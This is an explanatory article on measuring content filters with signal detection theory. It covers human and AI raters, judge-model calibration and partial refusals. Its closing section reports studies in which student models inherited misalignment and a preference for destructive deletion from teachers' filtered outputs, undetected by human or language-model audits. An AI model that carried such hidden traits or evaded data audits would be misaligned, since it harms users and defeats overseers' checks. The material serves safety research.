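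The log-linear correction is still in use. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies it when a rate is 0 or 1. In the study, 786 participants held ten-minute text discussions in groups of three, some of which included AI agents posing as people. Participants then judged whether each teammate was human or AI, making 1,572 judgments in all. They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI, which gives a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). The paper concludes that people did not distinguish the two above chance.

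Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant. The average was −0.012, and they took the clustering around 0 as evidence that the overall result did not hide a minority of skilled detectors. But each participant made only two judgments. Someone who judged one AI and one human teammate can only have hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1, which the correction turns into 0.25 or 0.75. That person's d′ can only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35, so it is a very poor measure of their skill.

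### A model with both raters and images

The effective-sample formula allows for several raters judging the same image, but not for each rater judging several images. A probit mixed model handles both. It predicts the probability P that rater i says yes to image j:

z(P) = −c + d′x_j − u_i + v_i x_j + w_j

- **x_j** is +½ for a filtered image from a harmful source and −½ for a sham edit.
- **c** and **d′** are the criterion and sensitivity of an average rater. Without the other terms, the equation is just their usual definitions rearranged.
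- **u_i** is how much stricter rater i is than average.
- **v_i** is how much more sensitive rater i is than average.
- **w_j** is how much more image j looks as if it contains the content than other images of its kind.

"Probit" means that the model uses z to turn probabilities into distances. The last three terms are random effects, which means the model treats these raters and images as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The effects are crossed because every rater can judge every image.

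Letting the spread of w differ between filtered images and sham edits is worthwhile because a few failed edits would widen it for the filtered images. The largest values of w would then indicate which edits failed.

Standard software can fit the model to the raw yes-or-no answers. *Signal Detection Models*, an online tutorial for the programming language R, first fits it to one person's judgements of 47 old and 53 new items in a memory test. That person's d′ was 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.90. According to the tutorial, the same approach extends to variation across participants and items.

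The model also avoids the downward bias that comes from pooling raters with different criteria. If the raters are equally sensitive and their criteria vary with a standard deviation of σ, the pooled d′ is the true value divided by √(1 + σ²). For example, if d′ is 1 and σ is 0.75, the pooled estimate is 0.80. This bias makes the filter look better than it is, and recruiting more raters doesn't remove it. Calculating d′ separately for each rater avoids the bias but requires each rater to judge enough images.

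Differences between images lower a pooled d′ in the same way, but the lower figure isn't always wrong. It correctly describes how well someone could sort outputs picked at random, because variation between images makes that task harder. Differences in strictness between raters don't affect what any one rater can see.

The mixed model can't make up for having too few images either. If w has a standard deviation of 1, the margin around d′ for 18 filtered images and 18 sham edits can't fall below about ±0.65, no matter how many people judge them. More raters can even make a wrong model look more certain. In simulations for *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (2026), even d_a, which allows for unequal spreads, produced too many false positives with 100 participants and only 64 trials. With so few trials, the estimate of the two spreads was slightly off, and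 the large number of participants turned that small error into significant results.

### Why a non-significant d′ does not show absence

When d′ doesn't differ significantly from 0, raters may be unable to perceive the content, or the study may have been too small to detect that they can. Psychologists who study unconscious perception and learning have argued about this for years. To show that something affects people unconsciously, they have to show that people are unaware of it, and their usual evidence is a non-significant result on a test of awareness.

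In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) reviewed 73 studies of one such effect, contextual cuing. Participants search for a letter T among Ls. Some displays recur throughout the experiment, and people get faster at finding the T in those. Afterwards they usually see old and new displays and say which ones they recognise. If they do no better than chance, researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious.

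If nobody had been aware, about 95% of the 181 tests of awareness should have been non-significant, but only 78.5% were. In the 96 tests for which Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size, people scored on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). A study of 16 people, the median sample, has only about a 21% chance of detecting an effect that small, which is almost exactly the share of tests that were significant. A study would need 84 people to have an 80% chance.

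Publication bias doesn't explain the result well. Significant results were more common in tests with more trials, whereas a bias towards publishing lucky positive findings should have made them most common in small, noisy studies. Even the non-significant tests showed some awareness when pooled, with an average effect of 0.16. The true average for all the tests may be somewhat below 0.31, because researchers often left out the statistics for non-significant results.

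Vadillo and colleagues argue that such weak awareness could still account for the large effect on search times, which is often more than one standard deviation, because the search task averages over hundreds of trials, while the awareness test rarely has more than 40. They also simulated people who remembered two of twelve repeated displays perfectly and guessed about everything else. The effect on the awareness test was only 0.44 standard deviations. A filter that fails completely on two pictures out of twelve could produce a similarly modest average.

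Later experiments have had the same problem. In one experiment in *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing*, participants said they recognised 55.8% of the old displays and 52.9% of the new ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.61). When the researchers combined three experiments, with 83 participants, the rates were 58.4% and 50.3% (p = 0.08). *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* extends the criticism to studies in which people learn to ignore a distracting item.

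Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance. But that group includes people who were aware and had bad luck on a short test. An operator would make the same mistake by showing each edited picture to three people and releasing the ones that nobody recognised. A picture that one viewer in five can recognise would pass that check about half the time.

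### Setting a limit in advance

The remedy is to decide before the study how large a d′ would be tolerable, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. This is an equivalence test. A full version checks both directions, but an operator mainly needs the upper one. The filter passes if

d′ + 1.645 × SE(d′) < the largest tolerable d′

which leaves a 5% risk of passing a filter whose true d′ is exactly at the limit. An inconclusive study now counts against the filter, so running a small study no longer helps it to pass.

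With 100 trials of each kind and a limit of 0.3, the filter in the earlier example would pass only if the observed d′ were below about 0.01, so even a perfect filter would fail about half the time. The table shows roughly how many independent trials of each kind would give a perfect filter an 80% chance of passing.

| Largest tolerable d′ | Correct in a forced choice | Trials if raters say yes half the time | Trials if raters say yes 5% of the time |
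|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 80 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 220 | 610 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 490 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1,900 | 5,500 |

Repeated judgments of the same image count as fewer independent trials. If ρ is 0.3, an image can never contribute more than about 3.3 independent trials, however many times it is judged, so a limit of 0.2 would require at least 150 images of each kind, even with neutral raters. The top row uses the limit that Demanet and colleagues suggested for pixelated faces, which is much easier to test but allows a larger leak. The right limit depends on how bad it would be if someone recognised the content, so it can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone.

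Yan and colleagues' result shows why the limit matters. Their interval implies an upper bound of about 0.23 on this test, so they could have concluded that d′ was below 0.3, but not below 0.2.

The same logic applies to a count of failed edits. Peh and colleagues use it to check that an AI can't pass a test question without human help. They set a ceiling on the AI's pass rate in advance, run the AI repeatedly, and keep the question only if the upper confidence bound is below the ceiling. Ten failures in a row show only that the pass rate is below 26%, and 29 are needed to show that it is below 10%. By the same calculation, 18 edited images without a failure would be compatible with a filter that fails on 15% of images. An operator would need 59 images without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

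A Bayes factor can also support a claim of absence. It compares how probable the data are if d′ is 0 with how probable they are under a stated alternative. By convention, a ratio above 3 is substantial evidence and a ratio above 10 is strong. Suppose the alternative is that d′ is positive and most likely small, following the upper half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observed d′ of 0 then favours zero by a factor of 3.0 with 100 neutral trials of each kind, but only 1.7 with 25. Reaching a factor of 10 takes about 1,240 trials of each kind.

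The alternative has to be chosen carefully. If its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, the same 100 trials of each kind favour zero by a factor of 5.7, because the alternative now includes large leaks that the data easily rule out. When Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the 96 awareness tests, most favoured no awareness, but none strongly, while some strongly favoured awareness. Researchers using Bayes factors can also keep collecting data until the evidence is strong enough either way.

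The equivalence test seems the better choice for most filters. A filter rarely removes every trace, so the hypothesis that d′ is exactly 0 is probably false. An operator also mainly needs to know whether the leak is small enough to accept.

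## Can AI models replace human raters?

AI models can do much of the rating, but researchers still need human judgments to find out how far to trust the models. A model can check every image a filter produces, which few panels of people could do. But like a human rater, a model has its own sensitivity and criterion, and it may misjudge different images than people do.

### How software judged the *REVISION* filter

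Singh and colleagues tested their filter with NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, as well as with students. NudeNet gave the original nudity images a mean score of 70.51 and the filtered ones a mean score of 0. The abstract calls these scores detections, but they are not numbers of images. The researchers counted only certain exposed body parts, so the 0 is good evidence that the filter covered those parts, but weaker evidence about sexualised pictures of dressed people, which the students' category included.

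They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. For each image, they subtracted its match with an unsafe caption from its match with a safe one. After filtering, the difference rose from −0.089 to +0.078 for nudity and from −0.060 to +0.153 for celebrities, but only from −0.100 to −0.090 for smoking. Singh and colleagues suggest that a cigarette takes up too few pixels for CLIP to detect its removal, but failed edits would produce the same result. If CLIP's d′ for cigarettes is close to 0, its scores can't be used to judge whether any filter removes them. CLIP scores for images in which people had confirmed that the cigarette was gone would help to distinguish between these explanations.

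Singh and colleagues also compared three vision-language models as the filter's detector. The table gives the share of images in which each model flagged the category requested in the prompt.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 59.3% | 74.1% | 98.2% |
| Public figures | 82.9% | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Smoking and alcohol | 60.4% | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| All five categories | 88.4% | 84.5% | 83.1% |

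Over-flagging could explain Qwen's 98.2% for nudity. If Gemini flagged nudity in 2% of images that have none, its d′ would be about 2.3. Qwen would have the same d′ if it flagged 42% of those images. As with the students, each model's answers about images whose prompts didn't ask for nudity would give a rough false-alarm rate.

GPT-4o also declined to answer for 41 images, 40 of which contained public figures, and the paper counts each refusal as a miss. GPT-4o flagged 78.2% of the public-figure images it did answer for. Refusals raise the same problem as a human rater's Unsure answers, and a study should report refusals separately.

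### Prompts mostly move the criterion

A researcher can measure a model's d′ and c by showing it the same filtered images and sham edits that people would see and counting its hits and false alarms. If the model gives a probability with each answer, the researcher can treat the probabilities as confidence ratings and plot a full ROC curve from a single pass through the images.

Most recent studies that separate the two measures concern language models' decisions about text. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on harmful and harmless requests. It varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, using eight priorities at three levels of detail. Refusing a harmful request counted as a hit, and refusing a harmless one counted as a false alarm.

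The average c was 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusing and 0.55 when it stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed at about 2.4. Whether the prompt stressed refusing or answering also affected d′, but this effect was smaller than the effect on c and differed between models. The choice of model affected both d′ and c far more than the prompt did.

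The three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others. The study also relied on a small language model to sort the replies into six kinds, and a human checker agreed with only 69% of the final labels in a sample of 105.

A judge model's prompt can also greatly affect its results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions for judging whether a chatbot's response was harmful. With one judge model, the wording alone shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points.

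Telling a judge how common harm is may also backfire. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to shift language models' bias mostly moved the criterion, as intended. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while d′ shifted reliably in three. But in five of six model families, the versions trained to be assistants reacted too strongly to a stated base rate. A judge told that most images are clean could therefore become more reluctant to flag harm than the base rate justifies.

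Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, isn't a reliable way to adjust only the criterion either. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing temperature also changed measured sensitivity.

### Making a model readier to say yes, or better at telling

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test called FlipAct to find out why models fail to act when they should. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, so a model can't get both questions right just by knowing what a humidifier does. A rule scores each question, usually from −3 to +3, by how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. The researchers fitted a curve much like a psychometric function to each model's yes answers. The curve's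 slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion.

Researchers tested 44 open models on 1,880 questions. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 answered yes too rarely. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so replacing a judge with a newer version could reverse its bias.

The researchers also reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool was a mistake. Four of the 16 models they tested this way mostly showed a preference for the word "No". The same check would work for a judge of filtered images, which could be asked both "Is there a weapon?" and "Is this picture free of weapons?"

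Dong and colleagues then pushed the internal activity of Qwen3-8B towards yes answers and trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the result. This moved its criterion from +2.33 to −2.11 without significantly changing the slope, and accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. Training on the correct answers instead raised the slope from 0.47 to 1.09, moved the criterion to almost 0, and raised accuracy to 78%. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other tests.

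Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, studied a vision-language model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model first describes the damage in writing, then uses that description to rate the building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Zhou tried to correct its tendency to underuse the red rating by making it more "fearful". Zhou recorded how the model's internal activity differed between frightening and neutral photographs, then added half of that difference to its activity while it assessed buildings.

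| | Unsafe buildings rated red | Other buildings rated red | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| With added "fear" | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| With accurate descriptions | 23 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 2.42 | 0.91 |

The added "fear" raised the hit rate from 27% to 76%, mostly by lowering the model's threshold for answering "red". Adding a random direction of the same size, or one based on happy photographs, had little effect. In the last row, Zhou replaced the model's own descriptions with the correct ones from the dataset. Hits rose without any false alarms, as expected when the evidence improves. Most of the fall in c in that row follows from the rise in d′.

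The original model had no false alarms among only 28 buildings, so its d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±1.2. The drop in d′ from 1.52 to 1.03 could easily be chance, but the change in c is too large to be chance.

### Where models and people see differently

In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) proposed testing vision models the way psychologists test people. They plotted accuracy against the strength of a change such as blur or rotation, instead of comparing average scores. Their results, from millions of rendered scenes and altered photographs, cast doubt on claims that the models of the time recognised objects the way people do.

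Current models come closer to matching people, at least for blur. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared 14 vision-language models with four people who had named the objects in greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur. Blur reduced the accuracy of seven models, including three frontier ones, about as much as it reduced people's, and no model tolerated more blur than people did. However, the people saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have beaten the models with more time.

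Chen also used kappa to measure whether models and people missed the same photographs. Kappa was at most 0.35 between a model and a person, and 0.40 between two people. For blurred everyday objects, the best-matching models therefore agree with a person nearly as well as another person does.

Describing a viewer in the prompt didn't make the models' answers match that viewer's. When Chen showed the models clear photographs and told them they had extremely poor eyesight, the models still named 84–98% of the objects, while people at the matching level of blur were guessing. Researchers who want to know what a short-sighted user would see should blur the image rather than describe the user in the prompt.

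Other studies have found pictures that people can read and models can't. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) shows blurred, rotated and badly framed photographs of household products that sighted people recognise but none of four models fully identified. Models also missed hidden words that people could read in the CamHarmTI posts. If a filter leaves content that only people can make out, a model's score of zero would wrongly suggest that no harm remains.

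The opposite error is also possible, because a model may give the right answer without using what is in the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps and found that three fairly small models often kept the same answer throughout, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. A judge might report a gun because the scene looks like a robbery, which would show up as false alarms on sham edits of similar scenes.

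Ambiguous pictures allow a more direct comparison of criteria. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) had people and eight image classifiers label 300 generated pictures as "duck" or "rabbit". The pictures mixed the two concepts in different proportions. The classifiers generally switched labels more sharply as the mixture changed, which suggests higher sensitivity. But they were biased towards "rabbit", while people switched closer to an even mixture. A second experiment with elephants and rabbits gave a similar result, though with smaller biases.

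Hu and colleagues call this a two-alternative forced choice, but people chose between two labels for one picture, not between two pictures. Their answers could therefore favor one label, and the researchers wanted to measure that preference. The classifiers were not vision-language models, so the judges that filter studies use may not be biased in the same direction.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

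Even a good judge makes errors, so researchers get the wrong rate of harmful outputs if they just count the ones it flags. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests and use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In this correction, "sensitivity" means the judge's hit rate, not d′, and "specificity" means the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes.

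The judge flags some outputs correctly and some by mistake:

flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 85% sensitivity and 93% specificity flags 12% of filtered images. The true rate of recognisable content is then (0.12 − 0.07) / (0.85 − 0.07), or about 6.4%. Of 1,000 images, about 64 contain recognisable content, and the judge catches about 54 of them. It also flags about 66 of the 936 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

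*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This judge's errors cancel out at a true rate of about 32%. If 90% of the images were recognisable before filtering, it would flag 77% of all the images. Its raw figures would then show a fall of 65 points, from 77% to 12%, when the real fall was 84 points.

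Researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its answers with human labels on a calibration set, and treat those labels as the truth. If the human raters were reluctant to say yes, the corrected rate reflects their strict criterion, so the human labels need sham edits as well.

The calibration set adds uncertainty of its own. With n outputs for the judge alone, m₁ calibration outputs that people called harmful and m₀ that they called harmless, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

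[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 outputs, and people label another 200 random outputs and also find about 6.4% harmful, or about 13. The table compares what researchers could report.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 12% | ±2.0 points |
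| Corrected rate | 6.4% | ±5.3 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 6.4% | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 6.4% | ±2.9 points |

The raw rate has the narrowest margin but is wrong. The corrected rate is less precise than the rate from the 200 human labels alone, because most outputs are harmless and so a small error in the judge's specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. With a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate's margin would be about ±2.8 points.

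PPI++ starts from the rate in the human labels and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the 1,000 outputs and on the 200 human-labeled ones. In this example, the judge's 1,000 ratings improve the estimate about as much as 80 more human labels would, so the judge is useful but far from a replacement for human raters.

### When a calibration can be reused

The judge would save much more human work if researchers could calibrate it once and use it on every filter. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of harmful and harmless outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Such a change in the mix can bias other methods, including PPI++.

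Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that a judge's error rates often change. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is the denominator of the correction formula, so when it is small, any calibration error has a large effect on the corrected rate. One judge of biology answers had a J of 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for another. Using the same calibration for both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

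Filters seem especially likely to cause this problem, because faint traces of a gun are harder to detect than a whole gun. If the judge's sensitivity is 85% on unfiltered images but 50% on filtered ones, the 12% flagged rate corresponds to a true rate of 11.6%, not 6.4%. A filter that leaves fainter traces could look better only because the judge misses more of them.

A new prompt can also invalidate a calibration. The judge in the example has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0.22. If a new prompt lowered c by 0.5 without affecting d′, the judge would flag 21% of the same images, and the old calibration would convert that to an estimate of 18%.

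Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system under comparison, along with the difference in J and confidence intervals for both. When the systems are filters, people need to label some outputs from each one, and label new outputs whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. If J is low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

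## Is content that raters cannot recognise harmless?

Content that raters cannot recognise can still do harm. A partly withheld answer may look harmless to most readers and still help a specialist. A language model can also pick up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. A filter might make content less upsetting while leaving it recognisable, but the evidence for that is mixed.

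### Greyscale and blur for moderators

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tried two image filters with Google's content moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then filtered images for two weeks. The filter was greyscale for 76 moderators and blur for 37. At the end of each period, the moderators filled in the PANAS, a questionnaire that scores positive and negative mood separately.

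Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur, while negative mood didn't change with either. Moderators said greyscale softened the images and that blur was frustrating to work with. But they all saw the unmodified images first, so they may have felt better with greyscale partly because they expected it to help. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports a clearer benefit for video, where a cartoon-style filter significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions.

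Psychologists at Flinders University published a more controlled test in 2026. They randomly assigned 309 people from Mechanical Turk to view 32 images, most of them disturbing, either in their original form, in greyscale or with a moderate blur. Participants decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's. They reported their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

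The filters barely changed recognition. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, participants flagged an average of 13.56 unfiltered, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 in greyscale, though the researchers had excluded anyone who got more than three wrong. The filters didn't reduce distress either. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and Bayes factors favoured no difference by roughly 20 to 1. The effect on unwanted memories was less certain. People who saw blurred images had an estimated 42% more of them than people who saw the originals, but the 95% interval ran from 6% fewer to 112% more.

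In a second experiment, 365 other people chose their own format. Seventy percent chose the original images, and about half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. About two-thirds of the people who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said it made the images less affecting. Yet their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's, and they found the memories more distressing. That may be because the people who chose a filter were more sensitive.

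People who saw blurred images also said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details. The researchers suggest that this may have cancelled out any benefit, although they couldn't test the explanation directly. If they are right, false alarms can do harm too. Someone who mistakes a blurred picture of a sleeping man for a picture of a corpse may be as upset as someone who sees a picture of a real corpse.

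### Softened hate speech

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on text. The tool hides the name of the group a comment attacks and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. Moderators can click to see the original words.

Park and colleagues had 80 people in South Korea, in four groups of 20, act as moderators for a fictional news site. Each person rated the severity of 100 comments, half of them hateful, and decided which to delete. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw softened wording, and one had the full tool with the option to reveal the originals.

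Because half of the comments were hateful, we can estimate each group's false-alarm rate (F) from its accuracy and hit rate (H) as F = 1 + H − 2 × accuracy. The last three columns of the table come from that calculation.

| Group | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Normal comments deleted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 2.06 | 0.72 |
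| Hidden targets | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 1.85 | 0.83 |
| Softened wording | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| Full tool | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 1.68 | 0.29 |

All three modified versions significantly lowered the severity ratings. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80%, with no significant differences between groups. Park and colleagues suggest that the slightly higher hit rates in the last two groups came from more careful reading. But false alarms rose as well, so a looser criterion fits the estimates better. One participant who saw softened wording described deleting comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario". The estimates are rough because they rest on rounded averages and people within each group varied widely. In the group that saw the original comments, hit rates ranged from 5% to 98%.

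Three-quarters of participants agreed that the tool's softened wording had helped their mental well-being, and 45% said the same of its hidden targets. But questionnaires completed before and after the task didn't show a benefit. On a scale from −24 to 24, where higher scores mean more positive than negative emotion, the average fell from 12.00 to 1.95 with the original comments and from 10.35 to −0.30 with the full tool. Fatigue rose in every group. After the task, neither emotion nor fatigue differed significantly between groups.

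Park and colleagues offer several explanations. People took about 26 minutes with softened wording and 18 with the original comments, so they spent longer on each softened comment, and they had to work out what the original had said. The session may also have been too short for any protection to build up. The groups were small as well. A comparison between two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

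Hiding the target sometimes hid the offence, because the word under the grey cover was a slur. Some participants later said they would have deleted comments they had kept. The tool had made those comments less unpleasant for the moderator, but other readers would have seen the slur.

### Answers that withhold only part of the harm

Dangerous instructions do harm when someone uses them, and a reader may not be able to tell whether an answer would help someone do that harm.

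Many chatbot answers now withhold some information by design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training between its o3 and GPT-5 models. The company trained o3 either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. It trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, which can mean giving a general overview without the operational detail.

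Yuan and colleagues measured how common and how harmful the remaining failures were. A reasoning model graded each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high in harmfulness, based on how severe the worst outcome could be and how likely harm was. In a test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the GPT-5 answers that broke the policy were graded moderate or high, compared with 42.7% for o3. These percentages cover only answers that broke the policy, so they don't give the overall rate of serious failures.

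The frequency and severity of unsafe answers can also change in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training did slightly worse on a simple count of unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, but its failures on malicious requests in general were less severe.

People also rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers for the risk of enabling harm, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The reviewers had strong records on knowledge-work tasks, and Yuan and colleagues treat their ratings as a guide to how the general public sees safety. The ratings are therefore more useful for judging public trust than for finding technical harm.

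Suppose someone asks how to defeat a car's immobiliser, and the chatbot withholds the procedure but names the critical component. Most reviewers would see a refusal with some background, while a car thief with training in electronics might have all they need. The reviewers' d′ for useful information could be close to 0 even if a specialist's was high. Specialists should therefore rate technical answers. A stronger test would give some specialists the filtered answer and others a harmless one, then compare how well they do on a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

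### Severity ratings as several criteria

Severity ratings fit the signal detection model in much the same way as confidence ratings, with each boundary between levels acting as a criterion on the rater's internal scale of severity. If severity follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of answers above criterion cₖ is

Φ((μ − cₖ) / σ)

The choice of criterion can change which filter looks better, as in this invented example:

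| | Low or worse | Moderate or worse | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Filter A | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Filter B | 40% | 23% | 11% |

Filter B leaves fewer answers with any harm than filter A does, but more than five times as many in the worst group. Scoring the levels from 0 to 3 gives almost the same mean for both filters, 0.68 for A and 0.74 for B. When we convert the percentages with z, filter A lowers z by about 1 at each criterion, so it has shifted the whole distribution down. Filter B lowers z by 1.25 at the first criterion, 0.74 at the second and only 0.23 at the third. Under the model, filter B lowers average severity more than filter A does, but it also doubles the spread.

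OpenAI's human reviewers rated answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and Yuan and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or more as safe. o3 was safe 85% of the time and GPT-5 90%, so the unsafe share fell by a third, while the share rated 0 fell by half. The larger proportional fall doesn't necessarily mean that the training worked especially well on the worst answers, because shifting a whole bell curve also shrinks its far end by a greater proportion than its middle.

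Response bias can still distort severity ratings. If reviewers raised all their criteria by one standard deviation, the unfiltered answers in the table would get the same ratings as filter A's. Yuan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by showing the two models' answers together, in random order and without names.

A single scale works only if everything that affects the ratings can be placed in one order. A middle rating for a blurred picture might mean the rater clearly saw a minor injury or thought they might have seen a fatal one. Yuan and colleagues' four levels likewise combine severity with likelihood, so a very severe outcome and a likely moderate one can get the same grade. When these differences matter, researchers should ask raters separately how sure they are, how bad the content would be and how likely it is to cause harm.

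The ratings in *HateBuffer* may need more than one scale. When wording was softened, severity ratings fell but the hit rate for deletion rose slightly. If people had judged severity and deletion on the same scale with fixed criteria, both should have fallen. People may have lowered their criterion for deletion, or they may have rated severity by tone and decided on deletion by meaning. Some participants who saw softened wording said they judged the overall content rather than particular words. General recognition theory, which F. Gregory Ashby and James Townsend introduced in 1986, extends signal detection to several dimensions and can model such cases, but it needs more data.

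### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtered outputs can also become training data for other models. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even after filtering has removed every visible reference to it.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In one version, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

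A student model can pick up traits more dangerous than a fondness for wolves. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, and 29.55% of the student's valid responses were misaligned. Limiting how far the student could move towards the trait during training reduced this to 6.45%.

A human rater has nothing to recognise in a list of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits of training data would miss the signal. Liu and colleagues could still measure it because they knew the trait. They calculated how much more probable each sequence was when the model had the teacher's instructions rather than neutral ones. This difference can be negative for individual sequences, but it must be positive on average if the instructions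 affect the outputs at all.

A signal that is almost undetectable in one sequence can be obvious across a dataset. Suppose each sequence gives an ideal observer a d′ of only 0.05, enough to pick the one carrying the signal from a pair 51.4% of the time. If the sequences are independent, combining n of them multiplies d′ by √n, so 10,000 sequences would give a d′ of 5. A reviewer who checks the same sequences one at a time would approve nearly all of them.

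In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect in AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, then had it write plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. A filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "erase". Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

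Part of that increase came from the style of the plans, which taught students to act immediately. Dang and colleagues measured this with another teacher, trained on the same tasks but with reversible actions such as archiving. This teacher plays much the same role as a sham edit. Its students chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time, which still leaves a gap of nearly 29 points. The effect also varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

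A language model that checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction removed only one of 1,200, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. Software could still distinguish the biased teacher's plans from the control teacher's by phrasing alone, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.88. The actions in the biased teacher's plans were milder, so a reviewer could have noticed the difference and wrongly judged the biased teacher to be safer.

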